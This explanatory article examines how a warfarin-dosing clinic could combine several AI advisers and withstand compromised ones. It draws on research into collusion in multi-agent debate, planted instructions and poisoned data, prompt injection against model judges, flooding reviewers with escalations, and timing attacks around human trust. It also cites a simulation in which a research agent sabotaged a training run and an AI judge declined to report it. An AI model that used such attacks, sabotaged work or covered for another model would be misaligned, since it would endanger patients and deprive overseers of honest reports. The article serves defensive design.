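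Much of this agreement forms before any visible reasoning. Batra and colleagues took agents that were about to change their answer and made them answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. In 49 to 65% of cases, depending on the model, the agents already gave the answer they would later justify. The written reasons in a debate are therefore poor evidence that a model has checked the argument it accepted. Models also gave more weight to a peer described as having a good track record. If a clinic's software passed such records to the models, a compromised channel that had performed well for a thousand patients would be especially persuasive about the next one.

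A model can do better by reconsidering its answer alone than by debating. In one setting in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small model was right 48.3% of the time after correcting itself in isolation and 20.7% after debating with copies of itself. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that majority pressure suppresses independent correction and that weaker agents tend to defer to the consensus. Better instructions don't seem to solve the problem. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling models they would be rewarded for correct answers didn't significantly reduce the number of right answers they abandoned, and in many cases that number rose.

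Liu and colleagues found that honest agents switched to wrong answers much less often. Of those that began with the right answer, at most 3.26% switched to a wrong one. But an attacker can succeed without persuading any honest agent to adopt a wrong answer. In one of their examples, the two honest agents began with the right answer, then changed to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous" after reading what the three colluders wrote, and the orchestrator adopted the colluders' answer.

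Discussion was more dangerous when the agents could act. In one test, the task was only to update an address, but a planted instruction in a file that all five agents could read led them to an unpaid bill. An agent working alone read the bill and did nothing about it. In the debate, two of the five agents at first recommended paying it. After one round of discussion, all five recommended paying, and the orchestrator sent the money. A vote on the first recommendations would have rejected the payment by three to two.

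A hostile member can also stop a group from agreeing at all. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of small models to settle on a common number, with nothing at stake in the choice. Only 41.6% of the groups without a hostile member reached a valid agreement. Adding hostile members made agreement rarer but seldom led the group to an invalid number. In a clinic, such interference would cause delays and more work for the pharmacist.

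### Protocols that expect liars

Some researchers let agents exchange answers but limit which ones each agent adopts. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, attach a confidence score to each answer and let agents adopt answers from peers with higher scores. They report that groups of seven still reached the right answer with six faulty members. But the faulty members were mostly weaker models making ordinary mistakes, and each task used only ten questions, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly.

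A hostile model can claim to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tests the same protocol against members that always report full confidence, and proposes an alternative in which each agent scores its peers' answers itself. The agent ignores a fixed number of the answers it scores below its own, then uses the rest to revise its answer. In the test with the newest model, four honest copies of GPT-5.6 and three hostile members worked on competition mathematics.

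| | Honest agents' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 100% |
| After exchange, agents score their peers | 93% |
| After exchange, peers report their own confidence | 10% |

The new protocol did far better than the old one, but both did worse than no exchange. The four honest agents started with the right answer to every problem, so a majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time.

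Exchange helped weaker members more than stronger ones. On an easier set of mathematics problems, with one hostile member among seven, the new protocol raised the accuracy of two weak models from 43% to 60% and of four stronger ones from 68% to 71%. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* instead leaves out the discussion. Worker models answer at the same time, and separate evaluator models score the answers.

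### Recording answers before any exchange

A clinic can close the second route by recording every channel's answer before any answers are shared, and voting on the recorded answers. The attack by Ju and colleagues worked only through messages, so it couldn't have changed the answers the honest agents gave before the discussion began. When nobody is attacking, voting this way loses little accuracy if the channels are about equally good, judging by the roughly one-percentage-point gain Batra and colleagues measured from debate. The loss is much larger for weak models that could have learned from a strong one, like the Llama agents whose accuracy rose to 71%.

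The clinic can still let the assistants confer afterwards, as long as it keeps both sets of answers. Suppose three assistants first recommend 30, 32 and 72 mg, and after discussion recommend 70, 72 and 72 mg. Someone who saw only the second set would see near-perfect agreement on a dangerous dose. Comparing the two sets shows that two assistants more than doubled their recommendations after reading the third's. Discussion could safely add cases to the pharmacist's list, such as when it reveals a drug interaction that every assistant had missed, but it shouldn't remove a case on which the first answers disagreed.

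Recording the first answers doesn't remove the compromised channel's vote, and it doesn't help if every assistant has read the same poisoned page. Liu and colleagues found that a compromised orchestrator changed the final answer every time, so a simple program that no model can alter should collect and record the answers. The clinic must also check that the first answers were given separately. If one assistant writes its recommendation into the patient's notes and the next assistant reads those notes before answering, the second answer isn't independent, even though the software never started a debate.

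## How should disagreement be turned into a decision?

Once a clinic has recorded each channel's first answer, its adjudicator has to turn those answers into one dose or withhold the decision. Suppose three channels recommend 30, 32 and 72 mg of warfarin a week. Depending on the adjudicator, the patient could get 32, 45 or 72 mg, or wait while the pharmacist reviews the case.

| Adjudicator | What it needs | How an attacker can exploit it |
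|---|---|---|
| Exact vote | Answers from a short list of options | Force a tie or block agreement |
| Median | Numbers on one scale, most of them from honest channels | Pick the most harmful value within the honest range |
| Weighted vote | A reliable record of each channel's accuracy | Behave well until the channel has a large weight |
| Language model as judge | Only the answers themselves | Write an answer that misleads the judge |
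| Fixed rule outside the attacker's reach | A trustworthy measurement and a limit set in advance | Falsify the measurement or stay just within the limit |

### Votes, medians and weights

An exact vote is easy to check because a few lines of code can count matching answers, but small details of the rule can still change the result. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) found an attack on their own voting system, in which ten agents judged scientific claims. Five of the eight honest agents voted "insufficient evidence" and three voted "support". Two hostile agents also voted "support", and the published rules settled the 5–5 tie in favour of "support", although winning outright would have taken three hostile agents.

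Refusing to act on a tie prevents this attack. A stricter rule is to act only if the winning answer leads by more than the number of compromised channels. Xu and Ounis prove that the winner is then also the most common answer among the honest channels. With two hostile agents, the rule requires a lead of at least three. The rule reduced the share of cases that reached a decision from 90% to 72%, or from 92% to 64% if the hostile agents could read the other answers first. If a clinic has five channels, one of them compromised, and is choosing between two options, the rule requires at least four channels to agree.

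For a number such as a dose, the median is harder to manipulate than the average. In the example above, if the compromised channel recommends 720 mg instead of 72 mg, the median stays at 32 mg but the average rises from 45 to 261 mg. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proves a similar result for panels of models that score written answers. One biased judge can move the average without limit, however many honest judges there are, whereas a form of median resists this as long as fewer than half of the judges are corrupted. Extreme scores also occur without an attacker. In one multilingual test, the smallest judge's output was unreadable 33% of the time, and the software recorded those cases as scores of zero. Averaging worked better, though, when the only errors were small and random.

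An attacker can still move the median within the range of the honest answers. If two honest channels recommend 30 and 40 mg, a third, compromised channel can move the median to any dose between them. A larger panel narrows the range. If four honest channels recommend 28, 32, 34 and 40 mg, a fifth, compromised channel can move the median only between 32 and 34 mg.

The median can also discard the only right answer. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that an honest agent may be an outlier because it saw information that the others lacked. Suppose the patient has started taking amiodarone, which strengthens warfarin's effect, and only one channel reads the pharmacy records that show this. It recommends 20 mg while the others recommend 32 and 34 mg, so the patient gets the median, 32 mg. Giving every channel the same drug list would avoid this, but a forged list could then mislead them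 all.

A weighted vote gives more influence to channels with better records. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) compared weighted voting with taking the median in groups of ten agents. Hostile agents always reported a low probability to make the group miss positive cases. With no hostile agents, the weighted vote missed 8.7% of positive cases and the median missed 12.4%. With three hostile agents, the weighted vote missed 18.0% and the median missed 27.6%. With five, the weighting stopped working because hostile agents dominated the record used to set the weights.

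That test favours weighting because an agent that is always wrong soon earns a bad record, but a backdoored channel would earn a good record until its trigger appeared. The standard weight for an independent voter with accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)), which is 4.60 at 99% accuracy and 2.20 at 90%. A channel with 99% accuracy would therefore outvote two with 90% accuracy. If the more accurate channel were the compromised one, the clinic would have no protection when the trigger appeared. A clinic can prevent this by keeping each channel's weight below half of the total.

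### Deciding whether two written answers agree

Written advice is harder to count as votes because a person or program must first decide which answers agree. "Reduce the weekly dose to 30 mg" and "reduce the weekly dose by 30 mg" differ by one word, but a patient on 40 mg would end up with 30 mg under the first instruction and 10 mg under the second. "Skip tonight's tablet, then carry on as before" and "omit one dose and change nothing else" share almost no words but give the same advice.

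One method represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and rejects any text whose numbers are too far from the rest. Xu and Ounis tested this against hostile agents that gave the same verdict as the honest ones but corrupted the reasoning. The honest explanations differed from one another more than the attacks differed from them. When set to reject 5% of honest explanations, the filter caught at most 8% of the attacks, while a simpler comparison of wording caught 38 to 80%. In a small test on eight tasks, a stricter answer format made the honest answers about twenty times more alike but left the attacks as far from them as before, so the attacks were much easier to separate.

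A clinic could have each channel fill in a short form with an action (raise, keep, lower or stop), a weekly dose in milligrams and a date for the next blood test. A simple program can compare the forms, and the pharmacist can read the explanations if the forms differ.

A language model can compare free text without a form, but it has to read text that an attacker may have written. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes this weakness in WebArena, a test for web-browsing agents that uses a model to judge whether some answers are correct. WebArena's software copied the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without separating it from the instructions, so an answer could include instructions to the judge. The judge's single verdict decided whether the answer was marked correct.

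Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reviewed 45 studies of language models used as judges. Tests of 15 attacks on 12 models found the judges broadly vulnerable, and changing the wording of a judge's prompt changed its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), filters can recognise attacks that give the judge commands, but detecting attacks that work through an answer's content requires comparing several judges' verdicts. The attacks in that paper succeeded 25 to 46% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models, and more than 72% of the time against two Gemma models. One Gemma model was almost seven times the size of the other, so size alone did not protect against the attacks.

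Using several judges helped, with attacks succeeding 39.4% of the time against committees of three, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. If the committees voted by majority and all the judges were equally easy to mislead and made independent errors, going from three judges to seven would have lowered the rate only to about 35%. The added judges were therefore probably harder to mislead than the first three.

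A judge's decisions can depend heavily on what it reads. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), models decided whether to approve an agent's requests. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, refused 30% of attacks when it read a narrated request and 100% when it read an approval card. With the card, it also refused 9% of harmless requests. If a clinic wants a model to read the explanations as well as the forms, it can let the model send extra cases to the pharmacist but never clear one. An attacker who misled the model would then gain nothing that the forms did not already allow.

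### Checking advice against a physical measurement

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested a fixed rule that checks an AI agent's advice on machine maintenance. The agent reads sensor data, looks up procedures and issues work orders. A separate program uses the sensor data to predict how many more operating cycles the machine will last. The main tests used simulated aircraft engine data.

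The attacker can plant text in the documents the agent retrieves, make small changes to the sensor data, or both. The attacker cannot change the prediction program, its calibration data, the fixed rule or the code that applies the rule, because these are all outside the agent's environment. In the harder tests, the attacker also knows every threshold.

ConfGuard makes two checks:

1. The history check runs before the agent decides. An engine's remaining life cannot rise, and it can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If a new prediction departs too far from this pattern, given the predictions already accepted for that engine, the case goes to a person.
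2. The decision check runs after the agent chooses an action. The rule requires immediate maintenance if even the top of the predicted range is below 25 cycles, no action if even the bottom is above 60, and an inspection otherwise. If the agent's order differs, it gets one chance to correct it before the case goes to a person.

Suppose the predicted remaining life is 42 to 98 cycles, and a planted bulletin persuades the agent to order an immediate replacement. The agent may still truthfully report 70 cycles, so checking that number would not reveal the manipulation. The decision check rejects the order because the rule requires an inspection.

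The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the agent was based on a Qwen model.

| Attack | Defensive prompt only | History check only | Decision check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text that changes the urgency | 29% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered sensor data | 54% | 8% | 88% | 12% |
| Planted text and altered sensor data | 67% | 9% | 88% | 12% |
| Planted text that changes another detail, such as a part number | 18% | 16% | 18% | 16% |

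Arunkumar and colleagues stress that the 0% follows from the design, because the rule doesn't use the planted text and rejects any order with a different urgency. The rule protects only the urgency of the work, so a planted part number usually gets through. Used alone, the decision check also made attacks on the sensor data more successful, because the agent had often chosen a harmless inspection and the check made it follow the false reading instead. A warfarin formula given a false INR would cause the same problem by overruling a cautious assistant.

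A patient attacker can also get past ConfGuard's history check. An attacker with only one attempt could cause a false alarm on 4.6% of readings from healthy engines, compared with 52.9% if the check used a fixed range for all engines. But each accepted prediction becomes part of the history used to check the next one, so an attacker who makes a series of small changes could cause false alarms on 63.8% of healthy readings. Updating that history only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0%.

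A clinic that allowed any weekly dose increase of up to 10% would have a similar weakness, because a dose of 30 mg could rise to 64 mg in eight weeks. The clinic should also check each new dose against the last one a person confirmed and against an INR result obtained directly from the laboratory.

### An attacker who only wants disagreement

An attacker who can't change a system's decisions may still be able to stop it from making any. Arunkumar and colleagues treat this as a second aim of the attacker, because their system escalates to a person when data looks suspicious. When they altered the sensor data to trigger as many escalations as possible, 96.1% of decisions went to a person, compared with 2.7% for ordinary readings.

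They offer no tested defence, but they point out that the attack is conspicuous and suggest watching for an escalation rate well above normal and limiting how often each machine can escalate. A limit also needs a rule for what happens once the system reaches it. If the system then acts without review, the attacker can use up the limit before attacking the decision.

To estimate the workload, suppose a clinic sets doses for 100 patients a day, with two options for each patient. Each honest channel is independently right 90% of the time, and each escalation takes the pharmacist 30 minutes, as Arunkumar and colleagues assume for a maintenance planner. The attacker controls one channel and uses it to cause as many escalations as possible.

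| Rule for acting | Escalations a day, no attack | Hours of review | Escalations a day, under attack | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two channels agree | 18 | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Three of three agree | 27 | 13.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Four of five agree | 8 | 4 | 34 | 17 |

A pharmacist can review 16 cases in an eight-hour day. During an attack, the clinic would need more than six pharmacists under either unanimity rule, but only about two under the four-of-five rule. Compared with a pair, using three more channels and the four-of-five rule would save 33 hours of review a day during an attack and 5 hours a day normally.

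Too many harmless cases can also cause a reviewer to miss a dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases, but whose reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. This reviewer would miss about 44% of the dangerous cases if they reviewed all 100 cases in a day, but none if there were only 18.

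In Turan's simulation with this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system escalated everything, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports that flooding an approver with requests succeeded every time without limits and 45 to 60% of the time with them. In its simulation, attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about everything and 62% when it asked about nothing. Both simulations rely on assumptions about how people tire, so the exact percentages mean little. But they suggest that a clinic should escalate only the cases that most need the pharmacist's attention.

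The clinic also needs a plan for days when there are more escalations than staff can review. The pharmacist could start with patients whose INR is outside the safe range, while patients with a stable INR stay on the last dose that a person confirmed. Staff could also work out the right dose by hand for a few disputed cases and suspend the channel that got them wrong. Suspending whichever channel is most often in the minority would be quicker, but it could remove an uncompromised one.

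### Asking a model to doubt its data

An easier response to suspicious advice is to ask the model whether it trusts its source. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this after planting false entries in a database that AI agents consult about computer code. The entries described a safety function that did not exist. When asked directly whether the code was protected, nine models from three companies accepted the false entries in all 269 completed trials. When asked a more open question, three of the models accepted them 3 to 55% of the time.

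The researchers then tried two follow-up prompts on three models. In the named prompt, they told the model that the data might be fabricated and asked whether an attacker could have planted the particular entry. In the general prompt, they asked the model to reconsider the quality of its evidence without naming a threat.

| Model | Named prompt, poisoned data flagged | General prompt, poisoned data flagged | General prompt, clean data flagged |
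|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The general prompt flags clean and poisoned data equally often, so it does not help detect poisoning. If one entry in a hundred is poisoned, a flagged entry still has a one in a hundred chance of being poisoned. Standing instructions to verify all data had no measurable effect.

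The results for the named prompt come from tests in which the models queried the data themselves. When the researchers pasted the data into the question instead, GPT-5-mini caught only 43.3% of the poisoning and Gemini 26.7%. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the named prompt on clean data, so some of its success may come from models agreeing with any specific accusation.

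Even a reliable prompt that names the suspected tampering would not replace a second source. A clinic would have to doubt its table of amiodarone interactions already before it thought to ask whether an attacker had forged it. If the model then flagged the table as suspect, the clinic would still not have the right dose.

A second source can reveal a problem that nobody suspected. When the agents could also search the code, which lacked the safety function, the share of agents that trusted the database fell from 100% to 0% for two models and to 25% for the third. This test had only ten trials per model, and the code clearly contradicted the database. In another test, the second source had no record of the safety function, and the agent explained this away by saying that not every change gets recorded. A clinic's second source should therefore cover the question well enough to contradict a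 false answer.

### Separating the proposer from the approver

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that an AI process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve or audit it. The risk of losing their jobs or professional standing discourages people from misusing authority. An AI system has no career to lose, and retraining it, switching it off or holding its owner liable does not give it a personal stake when it chooses an action. DeBardeleben concludes that the organisation has to build the missing restraint into the way it uses the system.

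His example is an agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the run finish by loosening a tolerance or removing a diagnostic test, but this would also hide the evidence that something was wrong. He suggests showing a critic both the proposed change and the evidence behind it, requiring separate approval for sensitive actions, and limiting what the program that carries out those actions can access. An auditor would later review a long series of actions, because a gradual change can look harmless at every step.

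In the clinic, the assistant could propose a dose, the formula and the pharmacist could serve as checks on it, and somebody else could review each month's prescriptions together. That reviewer could notice that doses for patients on amiodarone had been rising gradually, even if each increase was small enough to be approved.

A second model's approval isn't necessarily independent. DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report the sabotage. He recommends giving the reviewer a different task, different information or a different design.

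He also admits that the separation fails if the models share a hidden weakness, read the same misleading material or depend on the same compromised tool. A malicious developer could influence several models, and a capable enough system might learn to manipulate its reviewers. He therefore claims only that separation makes it harder for a harmful action to pass unnoticed. He supports this with argument and examples, and doesn't measure how much harm the arrangement prevents.

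### Which decisions justify the cost and delay?

A clinic can take a majority vote of three channels with fewer answers by asking two first and consulting the third only if they disagree. If the first two agree, the third can't change the result. With two options and honest channels that are independently right 90% of the time, the clinic would need an average of 2.18 answers per patient instead of 3. But an attacker who controls the third channel would know that its answer decides every case it receives.

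Human review usually costs more than the extra computing. Arunkumar and colleagues price each escalation at $45. At that rate, a rule that escalates 18% of cases costs $8.10 per patient. If a serious bleed cost $50,000, the figure they use for an engine failure, the reviews would pay for themselves by preventing one bleed in about 6,200 decisions. Spending the same $8.10 on an appointment reminder would be wasteful, because a mistake there can be fixed with a phone call.

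ConfGuard's figures show how much the value of a check depends on whether anyone is attacking. When attackers used both planted text and altered sensor data, decisions cost an average of $55 each with both checks and $587 with only a defensive prompt. Without an attack, decisions with both checks cost $6.90 each. During forced escalation, review alone cost $43 per decision and produced no useful maintenance.

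Most of the delay also comes from people. ConfGuard's checks took about a ten-thousandth of a second, while the agent typically took 23 seconds to answer. Channels that run at the same time take only as long as the slowest one, but a pharmacist needs half an hour, plus any time the case waits in the queue.

DeBardeleben argues that the strength of a control should depend on how much harm an action could do, how uncertain it is, how easily someone can reverse it and how likely the organisation is to notice a failure. The clinic might apply this as follows.

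| Decision | Consequence of a mistake | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Wording an appointment reminder | Easy to correct | One channel |
| Keeping a stable patient's dose | The next blood test will probably reveal it | Assistant and formula, with a pharmacist only if they disagree |
| Changing a dose by more than 20%, or adjusting it for a new drug | Possible bleeding or clotting before the next test | Three channels, with a pharmacist if any of them disagrees |
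| Treating a patient who is already bleeding | Any delay could be fatal | Doctor follows the emergency protocol, and staff review the case afterwards |

An attacker who knows about the 20% threshold could raise the dose in several steps that each stay below it. The clinic should compare each new dose with the last one a person confirmed, so that a series of small increases eventually triggers the stricter check.

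## Do people use conflicting AI advice well?

A doctor or pharmacist can serve on a panel as one more channel or as the adjudicator. Both roles require independent judgement, which experiments show people easily lose once they have seen an AI's recommendation.

### What a wrong prediction does to a clinician

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested how AI predictions affect people who monitor hospital patients. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations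 on the relevant data, both or neither.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI, although the university's summary puts the gain at 50 to 60%. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120% worse. Suppose that without AI, participants rated their concern four points higher for emergencies than for other cases, on average. A 60% improvement would widen that gap to 6.4 points, a 100% decline would close it, and a 120% decline would put emergencies 0.8 points below other cases.

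The participants and the algorithm had different weaknesses, so they could have made a useful pair of channels. Without AI, participants easily handled some of the cases the algorithm got wrong. But when they saw the wrong prediction first, they tended to make the same mistake. Adding annotations made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. The researchers think this happened because the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, not because participants were lazy.

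Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
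|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experimenters earned trust before giving bad advice, much as a patient attacker would. But they made nearly a third of the later suggestions wrong, and real radiologists might learn to distrust a tool with so many errors.

If a clinic counts the doctor as a channel, showing the doctor the compromised assistant's answer first can make the majority much less accurate. The earlier panel of one compromised channel and two honest ones was right for 81% of patients. Suppose the honest channels are a dosing formula and a doctor. If seeing the assistant's answer first lowers the doctor's accuracy from 90% to 45.5%, the rate for the most experienced radiologists, the majority is right for about 41% of patients.

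A missing alarm can influence people just as a wrong recommendation can. In interviews for *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, several nurses described colleagues who suspected a patient was deteriorating but did nothing because the risk score was still below its threshold. An attacker might therefore do harm by keeping a score low, without making a recommendation that somebody could question.

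### Judging the case before seeing the advice

The obvious remedy is for the doctor to decide on a dose before seeing the software's recommendation. *First Impressions* (2026) offers some support from a much lower-stakes setting, AI summaries of user reviews. The summaries had the most influence on people who saw them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion.

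The doctor's first answer has to remain on record, because people may abandon it later. In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical professionals in pathology shifted their judgements towards the AI's predictions whether or not the system was accurate. The shift exceeded the 50% that the study cites as a benchmark for rational use of advice. A doctor who first chose 30 mg and then moved halfway towards a compromised assistant's 72 mg would prescribe 51 mg. Time pressure strengthened the effect, so a busy clinic is probably more exposed than a quiet one.

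Clinicians can think through a case before consulting an AI and still benefit from its knowledge. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which some clinicians used an AI as a first opinion on a diagnosis and others as a second opinion. Scores for decisions about what to do next were 14.9% higher with the AI as a second opinion than with conventional resources alone. In the second-opinion group, scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

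Clinicians spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when the AI came second and 631 seconds when it came first, a difference that could have been due to chance. Six participants, all in the second-opinion group, didn't follow the study's instructions. Without them, the second-opinion average rose to 723 seconds, and the difference of 92 seconds was statistically significant. At that rate, 100 patients would take an extra two and a half hours, though a routine warfarin dose should need less thought than a diagnosis. The six participants' failure to follow instructions is a reason for the clinic's software to hide the recommendation until the doctor has entered a dose, rather than trusting staff to look away.

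### When several advisers agree

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, saw the advice with a short explanation from each adviser, and answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, and participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

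On the income task, participants were slightly more accurate with three advisers than with one (73.7% versus 70.6%). The dating task showed a similar gain, but the reoffending task showed no significant difference. Participants did not do significantly better with five advisers than with one on any task. When the five split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve participants' answers, and some participants found disagreement confusing.

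The table shows what happened with three advisers when a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Adopted a right majority answer: unanimous panel | Adopted a right majority answer: split panel | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
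| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

People were more likely to follow the panel when it was unanimous, whether it was right or wrong. Unanimity also raised their confidence, while a single dissenting adviser lowered it. An attacker who controlled one adviser could exploit both effects by agreeing with the others when they were wrong and dissenting when they were right. The table probably overstates the attacker's gain, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomly assign how the advisers split. Advisers may have disagreed mostly on cases that were also hard for people.

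The advisers in this experiment were small decision models trained on the same 500 examples, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people trust agreement that doesn't make advice more likely to be right. Its 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

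When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right recommendations that people accepted from 70.8% to 80.0%, but it lowered the share of wrong recommendations that they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants therefore gained confidence from an agreement that carried no information. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Ignoring the disagreement was reasonable here, because it didn't predict errors either. In a clinic, disagreement often would predict errors, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would learn to use it.

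A clinic that displayed three answers from one model would risk the same false reassurance. It also could not count on people to treat conflicting answers as a warning. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) showed people several responses from one model, and in interviews, participants did not always see disagreement as a bad sign. The study suggests that varied answers can make a model seem more knowledgeable.

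*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) came closer to simulating a coordinated attack. The study put 127 people in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents, each of which argued for or against the participant's opinion according to a plan. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. A lone opponent had the least effect. In a third version, one agent opposed the participant from the start and the other two switched to its side later. These participants ended up more confident than those who faced a lone opponent throughout, perhaps because they took the growing agreement as additional evidence. A doctor who watched AI models converge during a debate might make the same mistake.

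Some participants noticed that the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, suspected coordination, and held their own view more firmly. But Lee and Lee measured changes of opinion, not whether people ended up right. None of these experiments tested whether people can pick out one deliberately compromised adviser among honest ones, as a clinic's staff would need to do.

### Rejecting good advice

A second opinion can also make people too sceptical. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. In the first of three experiments, with 428 participants, some also saw another person's opinion. Those participants followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right. They took longer to decide, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.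 A second experiment, with 516 participants, produced similar results when the researchers attributed the second opinion to another AI.

The quality of the second opinions explains part of this. One group of participants saw opinions that matched the AI's only 30% of the time. The AI was right on 75% of the reviews, so those opinions were right on at most 55%. A clinic that adds a weak model for variety could likewise teach its staff to ignore a good one.

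Even without a weak adviser, general suspicion leads to worse decisions when most advice is sound. Suppose an honest assistant chooses the right one of two options for 90 of 100 patients, and the doctor normally follows it. After a warning about data poisoning, the doctor rejects a tenth of its recommendations at random. On average, this turns nine correct decisions into mistakes and corrects only one mistake, a net loss of eight. If the assistant were compromised and always wrong, the same suspicion would give ten more patients the right treatment. It would therefore do more good than harm only if the chance of compromise were above 8 / 18, or about 44%.

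People do only slightly better than chance. Participants in the used-car experiment overrode 30.5% of the recommendations, and about two-thirds of those were right. The clinic can reduce the harm from these mistakes by having a suspicious doctor send the case to the pharmacist instead of choosing the other option. A false suspicion then leads to half an hour of review rather than a wrong dose, provided that an attacker isn't flooding the pharmacist with cases.

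### An attacker who manages trust

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, model how an attacker might take advantage of changing trust. Their results come from a simulation with no human participants. The simulated person has a reliance score and follows the AI whenever the score is at or above a threshold. After each task, the score moves towards a rating of the AI's latest performance. With the weights used in the simulation and other influences left out, the rule is

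new reliance = 0.8 × old reliance + 0.2 × latest rating.

Suppose a doctor starts with a score of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.7. A bad recommendation gets a rating of 0 and a good one gets 0.9. One bad recommendation lowers the score to 0.64, so the doctor stops following the assistant. A good recommendation for the next patient raises it to 0.692, still below the threshold. A second raises it to 0.734, and the doctor starts following the assistant again.

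In the simulation, the attacker did best by attacking only two of the ten tasks, one at the beginning and one at the end. The good advice in between restored the person's trust. Attacking twice in a row was less effective because the person was already ignoring the AI by the second attack. A lower threshold, meaning a more trusting person, made the system more vulnerable.

The number of attacks depends on values that Fan and colleagues chose, and the model assumes that people notice bad advice quickly. That may be true for a driver whose car speeds up at a stop sign, but a doctor may not learn that a warfarin dose was wrong until the next blood test. By then, the assistant could have misled many other patients. The delay would favour an attacker who strikes often before any results come back.

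An attacker may want people to stop trusting an AI. Fan and colleagues also treat lost trust mainly as a limit on the attacker, since the AI can't mislead people who ignore it, but they cite research in which people hesitated to use an AI again after seeing a few conspicuous errors. A few absurd dose recommendations, or a false rumour that somebody had poisoned the training data, might persuade a clinic to abandon a sound assistant. It is uncertain how long the distrust would last, because a run of good advice is less effective at dispelling a suspicion of tampering than at restoring trust after an ordinary mistake.

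### Helping people use disagreement

Showing people the argument for each side seems to help more than showing only that the models disagree. In *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), 178 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. A model advised them on 20 reviews and was wrong on eight. Some participants also saw a second model's opposite prediction and the words in the review that supported it. These participants followed the first model's wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw only that model's explanation. Highlighting a single model's evidence for both sides worked less well.

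Overall accuracy did not change significantly, so participants probably rejected more correct predictions too. The two models disagreed on every review in the test. In a clinic, two models would usually agree, so the doctor might pay less attention when they did disagree.

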